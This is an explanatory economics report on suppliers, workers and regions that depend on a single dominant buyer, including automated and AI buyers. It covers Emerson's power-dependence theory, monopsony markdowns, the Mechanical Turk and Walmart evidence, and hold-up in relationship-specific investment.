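# Economic Dependence on a Single Dominant Automated Buyer

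## What it means to depend on a single automated buyer

A supplier, worker or region is economically dependent on a dominant buyer when it earns much of its income from that buyer and would lose heavily if the buyer stopped purchasing. Mill towns, contract farmers and supermarket suppliers have long faced this problem. Automated buyers, which are newer, use software to make most of their decisions about what to buy, from whom and at what price. The software may serve a company, a large number of consumers, or an AI system that needs something for its own task.

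Amazon usually sent Nostalgic Warehouse, a maker of door hardware, a wholesale order on Mondays, but on 4 March 2019 no order came. After some days of silence, Amazon sent 105 orders for a bulk purchase that the two companies had already agreed on. The next day it cancelled them one by one without explanation, and a few days later it sent and cancelled 105 orders again, according to Digital Commerce 360.

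The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Amazon had stopped ordering from thousands of wholesale vendors, by consultants' estimates, and was steering them towards its marketplace, where they would sell directly to shoppers through an automated system that needs no Amazon manager. One vendor who had sold to Amazon for five years asked about a missing order and got a canned reply. It is hard to tell how much of this was software and how much was policy. People at Amazon may well have chosen the goal and left the software to carry it out, but suppliers would see the same result either way.

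Nostalgic Warehouse sold less than $5 million of goods a year to Amazon, a sizeable part of its business, and had scaled up its operation to handle Amazon's volume. It also supplied Home Depot and Build.com. The sales figure alone is not enough to determine how dependent it was on Amazon.

### Dependence as a loss

Dependence is the loss a seller would suffer if a particular buyer stopped buying, after the seller has turned to the best alternative. Economists call that alternative the seller's outside option: the best it can get by dealing with someone else. As a formula:

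dependence = net income with the buyer − net income from the outside option

When a buyer cancels an order, the supplier's loss depends on its outside option, which is what other buyers would pay minus the costs of switching to them. Fortune (2025) describes a vendor that had been selling Chinese-made beach chairs to Amazon for more than a decade when Amazon cancelled a $500,000 order, which it said it had placed "in error". The factory had already made the chairs, so the vendor had to pay for them and look for other buyers. Suppose other shops would pay $400,000 for the chairs, and selling to them would add $20,000 in freight and storage. The vendor would then be $120,000 worse off than if Amazon had kept the order. If nobody else wanted the chairs that season, it would be $500,000 worse off.

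*Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) traces this idea of dependence through several centuries of writing on trade between countries. It credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the clearest statement of it, that a country's gain from trade equals the impoverishment it would suffer if the trade stopped. A generous buyer therefore creates more dependence than a stingy one, because the seller has more to lose. This means dependence is not a harm in itself, and sellers often accept it knowingly. Will Land, who runs an e-commerce consultancy, told the Los Angeles Times, "When you get used to those big checks, it's hard to pull away."

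### Emerson's account of power

The idea that a possible loss gives somebody else power comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. He argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and rests on dependence. One party depends more on another the more it cares about something the other can provide, and less the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere. For example, an employee who could take other jobs without much extra travel depends less on the present employer.

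Emerson then defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The gap between the two is A's power advantage. Suppose a supplier would lose $1 million a year without its main buyer, while the buyer would lose $50,000 a year by using another supplier. The buyer can press for concessions worth almost $1 million a year before the supplier does better by leaving, but the supplier can ask for at most $50,000 a year before the buyer goes elsewhere. This example is a simplification, since Emerson left the exact formula to empirical research and meant the theory to cover friendship and family as well as trade.

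In this sense, A can have power over B without using it. That power becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather refuse, but it can affect B's behavior even when A demands nothing. For example, the beach-chair vendor spoke to reporters anonymously for fear of retaliation, though nothing in the account suggests that Amazon had threatened anyone.

A buyer and a supplier can also depend on each other. Baldwin retold Norman Angell's story about two men in a leaky boat, one rowing and one bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard, and the bailer points out that the rower would then drown too. A supplier is in the bailer's position if its buyer cannot replace it, but not if the buyer can do so within a week.

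Emerson thought that unequal relations tend to shift, and listed four ways the weaker side can even them up. It can care less about what the stronger side offers, find other sources of it, make itself matter more to the stronger side, or join with others in the same position so that the stronger side has nowhere else to turn. Getting better at meeting demands is not among the four. A supplier that responds to a demand for lower prices by making its plant more efficient has made that demand easier to bear, but is just as exposed to the next one. Software may also weaken the third remedy. Emerson observed that people often bind a stronger party to them with prestige and recognition, which are easy to give, but a supplier that relied on a good relationship with a purchasing manager has less to offer an ordering program.

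### Sales share, market share and monopsony power

The share of a firm's sales that goes to one buyer is a misleading measure of dependence, though people often use it because it is easy to find. Two imaginary firms, each with $10 million in annual sales, illustrate the problem.

Suppose two firms each sell $10 million of goods a year. The first sells 70% of its output to one buyer, but its goods are standard and other buyers would take them at a 2% discount. Losing the buyer would cost it 2% of $7 million, or $140,000 a year. The second sells only 30% of its output to one buyer, but that output comes from a plant that fits that buyer and has no other use. Losing the buyer would cost it $3 million in sales, minus what it saves on materials, energy and labour. If those savings equal 60% of the lost sales, the firm would be $1.2 million a year worse off, more than eight times the first firm's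 loss. The second firm would be less dependent than the first only if the savings exceeded about 95% of the lost sales.

The first firm is not quite safe, though. At a 5% profit margin, $140,000 is more than a quarter of its profit. The 2% discount also applies only if no other suppliers are leaving at the same time. When a buyer drops thousands of suppliers within two weeks, many of them turn to the same few alternatives, and the discount grows.

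*Interdependence in World Politics* (Keohane and Nye, 2012) compares two countries that each import 35% of their petroleum, only one of which can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost. It calls the costs a country bears before adjusting to a price rise "sensitivity", and the costs that remain after adjustment "vulnerability". Dependence as defined above is closer to vulnerability, but a small firm can fail before it has time to adjust. Many of Amazon's vendors buy their stock from manufacturers months ahead, so a vendor that loses Amazon's orders may run out of cash in June even if it would have found new customers by the autumn.

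Suppliers can depend on a buyer that doesn't have the largest share of the market. *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (May and Lee, 2022), a background note for the OECD, describes a Korean case. The food-delivery app Yogiyo was the second largest in the country, with about 27% of sales through such apps. The Korean competition authority nevertheless found in 2020 that it held superior power over restaurants, because diners tended to use a single app. A restaurant that left Yogiyo lost access to Yogiyo's customers, however many people used the larger rival.

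Monopsony power is a buyer's ability to pay less than an input is worth to it without losing all of its sellers. In the textbook case, a large buyer facing many small sellers buys less in order to push the price down. May and Lee distinguish this from bargaining power, which arises when both sides have some market power and the buyer gets a lower price just by threatening to cut its orders. Dependence can increase either kind of power, but it describes one seller's relationship with one buyer. A buyer can have a lot of power even when each seller depends on it only slightly. Suppose 10,000 workers would each lose only $500 a year by changing jobs. An employer that pays each of them $400 less than it otherwise would saves $4 million a year.

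Some legal systems have rules for this situation. German competition law, as Haucap, Kerber and colleagues (2019) explain, forbids the abuse of "relative market power" even by firms that dominate no market. May and Lee report that in a 2018 case against the supermarket group EDEKA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required both that the retailer account for a considerable part of a supplier's sales and that the supplier have limited alternatives. The first of the two imaginary firms would meet the sales condition but probably not the other.

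Belgium's definition comes even closer to treating dependence as a loss. It depends on whether the weaker firm could switch to something comparable fairly soon, on fair terms and without excessive expense, according to Lexgo's *Abuse of economic dependence does not require contractual relationship* (2025). Belgian law also requires that the stronger firm be able to impose terms it could not get in a normal market. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026) describes a report that recommends dropping this requirement. That change would fit Emerson's power-dependence account, in which the ability to impose terms follows from the lack of alternatives.

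### Four things "automated buyer" can mean

A seller can depend on a single automated buyer in several quite different ways. These arrangements differ in whose money pays the seller and in who could reverse a decision against the seller.

| Automated buyer | Whose money it is | Who can change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A company whose purchasing runs on software | The company's | Managers who can override an order or alter the program |
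| One purchasing agent acting for many consumers | The consumers' | Each consumer, for that consumer's purchases; the agent's provider, for all of them |
| AI companies as a source of demand | The AI companies', including what they raise from investors and lenders | Executives and boards, and financiers who can withhold funds |
| An AI system that hires people for its own task | The person or firm that gave the system a budget | That person or firm, or the company that operates the system |

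Amazon is the obvious example of a company whose purchasing runs on software. Someone inside such a company has the authority to reinstate an order, but the supplier has difficulty reaching that person. Nostalgic Warehouse went eight months without a human contact at Amazon, and the one it was then given did not answer either. Book publishers had a similar problem when Amazon's orders fell, for a few of them by as much as 80% over four weeks. Publishers Weekly reported that one company received an automated response attributing the lack of new orders to Amazon's forecast and needs.

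A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches, negotiates or pays on behalf of a person or firm. If a million households let the same agent choose their detergent, a small change in how it ranks brands can move a million purchases, even though no household has any market power and the agent's provider never buys detergent. Online platforms are the closest well-studied case. In *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurs*, Cutolo and Kenney (2021) apply Emerson's theory to firms that reach their customers through a platform, and stress that the platform's owner can change the conditions of competition on its own. A detergent maker might have no contract with the agent's provider, but in Belgium that would not rule out a claim. Lexgo reports that the country's supreme court confirmed in February 2025 that one company can abuse another's economic dependence without any contract between them.

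The word "automated" applies more loosely when the buyers are AI companies. It mainly describes their product, and people may still make the large decisions about buying chips, electricity, buildings and human labour. These companies belong in this report because suppliers, workers and whole regions can come to rely on their spending as they would on any other dominant customer's, and because the people who can stop that spending include investors whom a supplier never meets.

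An AI system that hires people for its own task is the strangest of the four. The system may pick the worker, set the fee and judge the result, but the money comes from whoever gave it a budget, and that person may not know the worker exists. The worker can still look for other work, which is one of Emerson's remedies. Two others are to matter more to the stronger side and to join with other people to bargain with it. Both require knowing who the stronger side is, which the worker may not.

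### Several buyers that act like one

Having literally one buyer is the extreme case. Keohane and Nye call pure dependence rare, and most sellers can find another buyer at some price. A seller is more dependent the further its second-best offer falls below its best. A seller with twenty possible customers is close to having only one if that one pays twice as much as any of the others.

Separate buyers can also behave as a single buyer if they coordinate. May and Lee note that a few large buyers acting independently push prices down less than one buyer would, because each ignores the effect of its own purchases on the prices the others pay. Among buyers' cartels whose effect researchers have estimated, the median underpayment to sellers was 19.7%.

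Shared software could produce part of this effect with no agreement between the buyers. Suppose a supplier sells a fifth of its output to each of five retailers, and each retailer has a one-in-ten chance of dropping it in a given year. If the retailers decide independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in 100,000. If they all use the same program, and it makes the same decision about the supplier for each of them, the chance is one in ten. The supplier loses the same volume of orders on average in both cases, but under the shared program the other retailers are no longer an outside option when one drops it.

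Retailers that use the same purchasing program do not necessarily act as a single buyer, since differences in their stock and customers can lead to different orders. Even if they all drop a supplier at the same moment, that is different from holding down its prices. To hold prices down as one large buyer would, the program would have to take into account how one client's purchases affect the prices its other clients pay. Whether competition law would apply to such a program is less clear than for an ordinary cartel, because coordination without an explicit agreement is harder to prosecute.

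### The outside options of suppliers, workers and regions

May and Lee point out that the two sides' outside options set the bounds of any bargain between them. They add that an option may be costly to take up, risky, or only a partial replacement. These limitations affect suppliers, workers and regions differently.

A supplier's outside option is another customer, or another use for its plant and skills. Some apparent alternatives lead back to the same buyer. Amazon encouraged its wholesale vendors to become marketplace sellers, who paid it an average commission of about 15%. Switching would have changed the terms of their dependence without ending it. Nostalgic Warehouse also didn't want to switch because it would have looked like a competitor to the retailers it supplied, the customers it would need most if Amazon left. Losing only some orders can also do more damage than the size of the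 loss suggests, because a factory with high fixed costs that loses a fifth of its orders must spread those costs over the remaining four-fifths.

A worker's outside option is another job, minus the burden of getting it, which may include a longer commute, retraining, moving, or a partner having to find work too. The Economics Observatory gives the example of a chemical plant that is the biggest employer in its area and hires fewer people to keep wages down. Even if the plant is a minor producer in the world market for chemicals, its workers have few other employers to choose from because they look for jobs within driving distance.

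A region depends on a buyer through the local firms and workers that sell to it, and through the taxes and local spending that their income supports. Its outside option is whatever other business would grow or arrive in the buyer's place. That can take years, and the region's houses, schools and roads can't move in the meantime. Adding up the losses each resident would suffer alone understates the region's dependence. When two thousand workers are laid off in the same month, each has a harder time finding another job than one laid off alone would, because they compete with each other and the shops that might have hired them are losing customers.

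## How a dominant buyer pushes down wages and prices

A buyer that cuts the price it pays risks losing sellers, and the fewer it would lose, the more it can gain by cutting. The economist Joan Robinson worked out how far such a buyer would cut in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933), the book that introduced the word "monopsony". *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) explains that the Greek behind the word literally means a single buyer of fish relish. Robinson's model applies to anything a firm buys, but economists have mostly used it to study wages.

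### Why one more worker costs more than the wage

Suppose a town has a single employer, and each worker adds $40 an hour to its revenue. The residents differ in what else they could do with their time, so more of them apply as the wage rises. To attract L workers, the employer must pay an hourly wage of

w = 10 + 0.1L

It therefore takes $20 an hour to attract 100 workers and $20.10 to attract 101. The employer can't tell who would have accepted less, so it pays everyone the same. Hiring the 101st worker costs $20.10 for that worker plus $10 to give the other 100 a ten-cent raise, for a total of $30.10 an hour. That is still less than $40, so the employer makes the hire.

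Each hire raises everyone's hourly wage by 10 cents, so the raises cost more as the workforce grows. The 150th worker costs the employer $39.90 an hour, of which $25 is that worker's own wage and $14.90 is raises for the other 149. The 151st would cost $40.10 but add only $40, so the employer stops at 150 workers and pays them $25 each. In general, the hourly wage bill for L workers is 10L + 0.1L², and one more worker adds about 10 + 0.2L to it. Setting that equal to 40 gives L = 150.

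If many employers were competing for workers, any that paid less than $40 an hour would lose staff to another that offered slightly more. The wage would rise to $40 and 300 people would have jobs. The single employer hires half as many and makes $15 an hour on each, or $2,250 an hour in total. The other 150 people would each have added $40 an hour and would have worked for less, so the town also loses $1,125 an hour that nobody gets.

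Low pay and low employment go together here because the employer has to pay everyone the same. If it could set pay person by person, it could hire all 300 and pay each just enough to accept. The single wage also gives workers who depend heavily on the employer the same pay as those who don't. The first worker and the 150th both earn $25 an hour, although the first would lose almost $15 an hour by leaving and the 150th would lose nothing.

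### The markdown formula

The markdown is the gap between the value a worker adds and the wage the worker earns. Its size depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the number of workers changes when the employer changes its wage by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, an employer that cuts wages by 10% loses about 20% of its workers.

To see the connection, suppose the employer in the example considers cutting its $25 wage by one cent. It would save a cent on each of 150 workers, or $1.50. Supply falls by ten workers for each dollar off the wage, so it would also lose a tenth of a worker, and with it a tenth of the $15 it makes on each, which is also $1.50. At the most profitable wage, these two amounts are always equal. Writing A for what a worker adds and dL/dw for the number of workers gained per extra dollar:

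L = (A − w) × dL/dw

The elasticity is (dL/dw) × (w/L), so dividing both sides by w × dL/dw gives

(A − w)/w = 1/elasticity

In the example, the elasticity at the chosen wage is 10 × 25/150, or 1.67. One divided by 1.67 is 0.6, which matches the $15 gap as a share of the $25 wage. Researchers also express the gap as the ratio of the added value to the wage, 40/25 = 1.6, or as the worker's share of the added value, 62.5%.

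| Supply elasticity | Wage as a share of what the worker adds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.9 | 66% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |

### Employers can have power even when there are many of them

Few towns have a single employer, and for decades many economists considered monopsony a curiosity. Alan Manning's 2003 book *Monopsony in Motion* helped change this. It opens with the question of what happens if an employer cuts wages by one cent. In a perfectly competitive market every worker would leave at once, but in practice most workers stay, even where there are plenty of other employers.

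Workers may stay in a low-paid job because they don't know of a better one. Kenneth Burdett and Dale Mortensen built a model of this in 1998, in which workers hear about jobs only now and then, and move when an offer beats their current pay. An employer that pays little hires slowly and loses people quickly, but it makes more on each worker than an employer that pays well and has a larger workforce. Both can be equally profitable, so equally good workers can earn different wages at equally good firms.

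Caldwell and colleagues set out a simpler, one-off version, in which employers send offers to workers at random and each worker takes the best one. Suppose each worker produces $40 of value an hour, would work for as little as $10, and receives two offers on average. An employer that pays $10 hires only workers with no other offer, about 14% of those it contacts, but makes $30 an hour on each. The highest-paying employer pays about $36 and hires everyone it contacts, which gives it the same average profit per offer. The average employed worker earns about $31 rather than $40, even though no employer is large. If workers received five offers on average, they would earn about $39.

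Workers may also know about other jobs but not want them. A cashier who lives next door to the store and likes the manager won't leave for twenty cents more an hour. Caldwell and colleagues think such differences between jobs are probably the main source of employers' power. In *The Wage Standard*, Dube (2026) describes how he and two collaborators surveyed about 10,000 Walmart workers to find out how easily the workers could quit. Similar research has found that features such as dignity at work help keep people in particular jobs.

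Sometimes the law makes it hard for workers to change employers. A reform in the United Arab Emirates made it easier for migrant workers to do so when their contracts ended. The labor supply elasticity facing their employers rose from 1 to 2.5, according to research that Caldwell and colleagues cite. Under the formula, that would raise pay from 50% to 71% of what a worker adds.

### The Mechanical Turk experiments

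Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small tasks, such as labelling an image, for a fee that the buyer posts in advance. It has many buyers, and workers can switch between them in a few clicks. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) used two different methods in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* to estimate how much power these buyers have.

The first method was observational. The researchers collected records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017, and used the time each batch stayed on the site as a sign of how willing workers were to do it. In the raw data, better-paid batches took longer to fill, perhaps because harder tasks pay more. To account for this, the researchers trained machine-learning models to predict each batch's pay and time to fill from its description, size, time limit and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted also filled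 faster than predicted, but only slightly, with an elasticity of 0.08.

Those models could still have missed something that workers noticed, so the researchers also reanalysed five experiments in which the pay was random. In two, workers who had finished a task received an offer of more of the same work at a random rate. In the other three, the experimenters posted a simple task and asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future work. They randomly divided those who said yes into groups and offered each group the same new task at a different rate, which the other groups couldn't see.

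One of these last three experiments offered 1,800 participants three, four or five cents, with 600 people at each price. Of these, 357 people accepted at three cents, 351 at four cents, and 371 at five cents. Raising the pay by two-thirds, from three cents to five, brought in only 4% more workers. Pooling the three experiments gave an elasticity of 0.06, and the weighted average of all five was 0.14.

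Dube and colleagues calculate that if requesters use this power fully, workers receive less than 20% of the value of what they produce. That figure comes from a model, and the researchers didn't observe what a labelled image was worth to buyers. The experiments also measured quick decisions over a few cents. A requester who underpaid for months might get a bad reputation and lose more workers than the experiments suggest.

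The low elasticity is surprising because workers can move between jobs on Mechanical Turk so easily. The researchers suggest that workers have different tastes in tasks and find it hard to tell which ones are worth doing. Tasks vary in how long they take, how enjoyable they are and how reliably the requester approves payment, and workers couldn't sort them by hourly pay. The economist Peter Kuhn predicted in 2004 that information technology would make employers' power less important by making it easier to search for jobs, but on Mechanical Turk, at least, putting all the jobs on one website was not enough.

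### What a low elasticity does and does not prove

Douglas Staiger and colleagues found a similar elasticity, about 0.1, in the very different market for hospital nurses. A 1990 law made US Veterans Affairs hospitals raise nurses' pay by amounts that varied from place to place, and the number of nurses barely responded. Under the markdown formula, a nurse at one of these hospitals would add value worth eleven times her pay, which is hard to believe. The formula only works if the supply of workers is the employer's only constraint and it sets wages to maximise profit, which a public hospital doesn't try to do.

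A low elasticity is good evidence that an employer could have cut pay without losing many workers during the period studied, but it doesn't show that the employer did so. A minimum wage may prevent a cut, or managers may worry that staff would think it unfair and work less hard. Many large firms also pay the same wage in every town, even where they could pay less. Emerson drew the same distinction between having power and using it.

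Sometimes an employer starts using power over wages that it already had. Caldwell and colleagues discuss research by Daron Acemoglu and others on companies that brought in managers with business degrees. Wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, while productivity stayed the same. Apparently, the previous managers could have cut pay but had not.

The elasticity also depends heavily on the time period. In one setting, Ihsaan Bassier and Alan Manning found an elasticity of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run, once workers had had time to find other jobs. An employer that plans to stay in business has to consider the long-run figure. Experiments usually measure something closer to the short-run figure, so they can overstate employers' power.

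Caldwell and colleagues compiled 73 studies and found a median elasticity of 1.9 and a mean of 3.0. Half of the estimates were between 1.2 and 3.7. Estimates averaged about 2 in studies that used changes in a firm's wage and about 4 in studies of firms responding to a jump in demand for their products. The latter estimates may be too high, since a firm that needs to grow quickly will probably also advertise more and improve conditions.

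Putting the median into the formula doesn't show that workers in general get two-thirds of what they add. Even with the mean of 3, the formula implies that labour's share of national income could be as low as 47%, well below the actual share. Most employers seem to have considerable power over pay, but many don't use all of it.

### Measuring the gap in US factories

Another approach is to measure the markdown directly, as Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) did for American manufacturing plants in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, using administrative records going back to the late 1970s. They estimated how each plant's output depended on its labour and other inputs, calculated how much revenue one more worker would bring in, and compared that with the wage.

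On average, a worker added 1.53 times their wage, so they received about 65 cents of each extra dollar. Under the markdown formula, that ratio implies an elasticity of 1.9, the same as the median of the 73 studies. Across manufacturing as a whole, the gap between what workers added and what they were paid narrowed between the late 1970s and the early 2000s and has grown sharply since.

These estimates don't require data on workers quitting, but they depend heavily on how researchers model production. Caldwell and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found such results quite sensitive to modelling choices and measurement error. Researchers also rarely see all the money a worker receives, so some of the apparent gap may be unrecorded pay. The match with the median elasticity is encouraging but could be partly luck.

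### What happened where Walmart opened

Walmart is an obvious case for studying what happens to a place when a dominant employer arrives, which neither the factory study nor the Mechanical Turk study shows. Between 1990 and 2005, Walmart opened more than 1,900 Supercenters, huge stores that sell groceries and general merchandise. Each employed about 350 people, equivalent on average to 20% of the retail jobs and 2.5% of all jobs in its county before it opened.

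Walmart chose where to build, which makes its effect hard to measure. If it preferred growing counties, for example, its stores would appear to raise employment even if they had no effect. Earlier studies dealt with this in different ways and reached opposite conclusions about retail jobs. Wiltshire (2023), in *Walmart Supercenters and Monopsony Power*, used a better comparison group of 39 counties where local opposition had stopped Walmart from opening a first Supercenter. For each county that got a store, Wiltshire combined some of the blocked counties into a weighted average that had followed a similar path before the store opened, and tracked how the two diverged.

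Five years after a Supercenter opened, total employment in the county was 3.1% lower than in the comparison counties. Total earnings were 4.3% lower, though this estimate is less certain. In one of Wiltshire's three significance tests, fake openings in the comparison counties produced effects at least as extreme about a quarter of the time. Retail employment became about 20% more concentrated, measured by an index of each firm's share of local retail jobs.

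Retail jobs rose by about 2% when the store opened, but average retail pay did not rise. Wiltshire considers this a sign that the store had power over wages, since a large new employer in a competitive market should push pay up. But, as Wiltshire acknowledges, even a competitive employer could have hired hundreds without paying more if enough people nearby were willing to work in retail at the existing wage.

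Most of the job losses were outside retail. Employment in goods-producing industries fell by 5.6%, and total earnings there fell by 8.8%. Wiltshire argues that Walmart squeezed its local suppliers and bought much of its stock from elsewhere, while the stores it displaced had bought more from nearby producers. A drop in demand for local goods would reduce employment even in a competitive market, but it also removes jobs that Walmart workers might have moved to, so Walmart can pay them less.

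### How a minimum wage can raise both pay and employment

In Robinson's model, a minimum wage above the going rate can increase employment, whereas in a competitive market such a minimum reduces employment. The single employer in the example stops at 150 workers because hiring another would mean raising everyone's pay. A legal minimum of $30 removes that reason, since the employer must pay everyone $30 anyway. Each worker up to the 200th then costs $30 and adds $40, so the employer hires 200. Hiring more would again mean raising everyone's pay, and the next worker would cost about $50.

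| Minimum wage | Wage paid | Workers hired | Employer's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | 150 | $2,250 |
| $30 | $30 | 200 | $2,000 |
| $40 | $40 | up to 300 | $0 |
| Above $40 | none | 0 | $0 |

The change in the last row is so abrupt only because every worker in the example adds the same amount. In a real town, a minimum wage set too high would eliminate some jobs and leave others.

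Minimum wages have usually had small effects on employment. In a review that Caldwell and colleagues discuss, the median estimate was that a 10% wage increase reduced employment by about 1.3%. This doesn't prove that employers have monopsony power, because firms in a competitive market can also keep their staff if customers will accept higher prices. Stronger evidence comes from several studies that found better effects on employment in places where fewer employers did the hiring, as the model predicts.

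Wiltshire looked for the same pattern in counties with a Walmart Supercenter. The US federal minimum wage rose from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour in two steps, in 1996 and 1997. Wiltshire compared counties that already had a Supercenter with counties that had none but faced the same increase. In 1997, total employment was 4.7% higher in the Supercenter counties than the comparison predicted, and by 2001 retail employment was 11% higher.

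This is better evidence of monopsony power than the missing pay rise, because in a simple competitive market a higher minimum wage wouldn't create jobs. But the 1997 figure is suspiciously large. A typical Supercenter employed only about 2.5% of a county's workers, and retail employment rose by 1.8% that year, so most of the new jobs must have been outside retail. Other low-wage employers may also have had monopsony power, or the Supercenter counties may have been growing faster for some other reason.

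### Unions and countervailing power

A union can have the same effect as a minimum wage. If the workers in the example refused to work for less than $30, the employer would have the same reason to hire 200 of them. Joining together is also one of Emerson's four remedies for dependence. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that this "countervailing power" arises fairly naturally, because power on one side of a market gives the other side a reason to organise. Large employers therefore face unions, and large manufacturers face large retail chains.

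Choper, Lehner and Parolin (2026), in *Countervailing Powers*, combined the dates of Walmart Supercenter openings with a long-running survey that follows the same Americans. They found that Supercenters were less likely to open where union membership was high, even among the places Walmart had tried to enter. Where a store did open, union membership fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, mostly because of losses in retail. Earnings then fell faster for workers who had belonged to a union beforehand than for other workers.

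Galbraith would have expected unions to grow in response to a powerful employer, but here they shrank. Union members may have lost more because union jobs tend to pay better and Walmart was competing with the stores that offered them. Unions may be better at keeping a dominant employer out than at bargaining with it once it has arrived, although Walmart could also have avoided strongly unionised places for reasons the researchers couldn't observe.

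### Do consumers benefit?

The kind of power a dominant buyer has determines whether it passes its savings on to shoppers, which is the usual defence of such buyers. The American Antitrust Institute (2018) distinguishes classic monopsony power, which generally hurts both suppliers and consumers, from countervailing power, which reduces suppliers' profits and can help or hurt consumers.

Suppose a cereal company with a famous brand makes a box for $2 and sells it to small shops for $4. A supermarket chain gets the price down to $3 by threatening to drop the brand. The cereal company still makes a dollar a box, so it keeps producing. Each extra box now costs the chain $3, so the chain can make more money by lowering its retail price and selling more.

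Robinson's employer pays $25 an hour, but hiring one more worker still costs it $40, so it has no reason to expand and cut its prices. It produces half as much as competing employers would, and consumers will pay more if it makes a large part of what they buy.

Walmart probably has both kinds of power, and its stores did make groceries cheaper. Wiltshire cites an estimate by Jerry Hausman and Ephraim Leibtag that the savings were worth about 3% of average household income. That is less than the 4.3% fall in earnings that Wiltshire estimated, and Zachary Parolin, who worked on the union study, told INET Oxford that the cost to workers outweighs the lower prices. But the savings and losses don't fall on the same people. A retired couple gets the cheaper groceries and loses no wages, while a worker at a local food plant may lose a job. Some of the savings came from Walmart's very efficient distribution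 network, which didn't require power over anyone's pay.

ThinkSet's *Buyer Power, Labor Markets, and the Future of Competition Policy* (2025), written by consultants, makes a broader case for buyer power. It argues that a buyer has little reason to push prices so low that its suppliers fail, because it would lose what they supply. It makes an exception for labour, because workers have to earn a living and can't leave the market as a firm can. But some firms can't easily leave either. A supplier that has spent $10 million on a plant suited to only one customer will keep selling as long as the price covers its running costs, even if it never recovers the $10 million.

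## Why suppliers invest in serving one buyer and cannot easily leave

Suppliers often become dependent on a buyer by spending money to serve it better. They build a plant next to the buyer's, cut moulds for its parts or train staff to use its systems. These are relationship-specific investments, meaning spending on equipment, skills or location that is worth much less if the relationship ends. Once the supplier has spent the money, the buyer can demand a lower price, knowing that the supplier would lose even more by leaving. Economists call such a demand hold-up, and a supplier can make one too if the buyer is the one that can't back out.

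### A worked example of hold-up

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and will make 10 units at a running cost of 20 each. A buyer promises to pay 35 a unit, which is also what it would have to pay another supplier. At that price the plant earns 150 above its running costs, or 50 after the cost of building it. But the units fit that buyer's product, and nobody else would pay more than 22 each.

Before building, the supplier can turn down any price under 30, the least that would cover all its costs. Afterwards, it has spent the 100 whether it sells to this buyer or not. If the buyer cuts its offer to 23, the supplier earns 30 above its running costs by accepting and 20 by selling elsewhere. It will therefore accept any price above 22, although it would not have built the plant for less than 30. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that leaving costs the seller more than staying, even on terms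 it would have refused at the start.

The buyer may not get the price down to 22, because it would have to pay 35 elsewhere if the supplier walked away. Suppose both sides expect to split the difference of 13 a unit equally. The price is then 28.5, the plant earns 85 above its running costs, and the supplier loses 15 overall.

| Price per unit | Earned above running costs | Profit after paying for the plant |
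|---|---|---|
| 35 (the promise) | 150 | 50 |
| 30 (break-even) | 100 | 0 |
| 28.5 (an equal split) | 85 | −15 |
| 22 (other customers) | 20 | −80 |

A supplier that foresees this won't build the plant. The buyer loses too, since any price between 30 and 35 would have left both sides better off. But the buyer can't convincingly promise not to use the power it will have later.

The supplier is safer if the buyer would struggle to replace it. If the buyer had no other source and valued each unit at 45, an equal split would give a price of 33.5, and the plant would make a profit of 35.

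### Contracts, reputation and ownership

A contract could fix the price at 35, but the economist Oliver Williamson, whose work in the 1970s and 1980s made hold-up a central topic in the study of firms, thought that contracts would often fail. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and some people will exploit whatever the contract leaves out. He also pointed out that competition at the start doesn't protect either side later. Twenty suppliers may bid for an order, but once the winner has built its plant, it and the buyer can't easily turn to anyone else.

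Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) argued in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* that even a clear contract may not help much if going to court is slow and expensive. They cited Westinghouse, which had cancelled its commitments to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had not decided the cases, and the customers that had settled had accepted much less than their contracts entitled them to.

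Klein and colleagues used a printing press to illustrate how much a buyer can take from a supplier. A publisher pays $5,500 a day to use a press that someone else owns. If another publisher in the same place would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down by almost $2,000 before the owner does better by switching. That $2,000 measures the owner's dependence on the first publisher. With no other publisher nearby, the owner would have to move the press, and the amount at risk would be $3,000.

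This may explain why newspapers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally didn't. A newspaper needs a nearby press that is ready every night, so the press and the paper depend on each other. Book printing is less urgent, so a publisher can use a press anywhere in the country.

A buyer may also keep its promise because breaking it would damage its reputation. Squeezing the supplier in the worked example saves the buyer 65, but if the buyer wants ten more such plants, it will have to deal with other suppliers who remember what it did. Klein and colleagues note that this protection weakens when a relationship is about to end, because the side that cheats has less future business to lose.

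Another solution is for the buyer to own the plant. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore worked out the drawbacks of this in papers from 1986 and 1990. In their theory, owning something means the right to decide how it is used in cases the contract doesn't cover. If the buyer pays for and owns the plant, the supplier no longer has 100 at risk, but whoever runs the plant for the buyer is exposed to a different kind of hold-up.

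Suppose the supplier's manager could cut running costs by a total of 16 by putting in effort worth 10 to learn how the plant works. If the supplier owns the plant, it keeps the whole saving, whoever buys the units. If the buyer owns it, the manager's knowledge is worthless without access to the plant, so the two sides have to bargain over the saving. An equal split leaves the supplier's side with 8, which is less than the effort is worth. On this theory, the side whose investment matters more should own the plant.

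### Why firms accept such deals

Many suppliers do build the plant, some because they expect the buyer to keep its word. In the worked example, the supplier gains 50 if the buyer keeps its word and loses 15 if it doesn't, so building is a good bet if the buyer has more than about a 23% chance of doing so. An overconfident supplier may overestimate that chance or its own ability to deliver.

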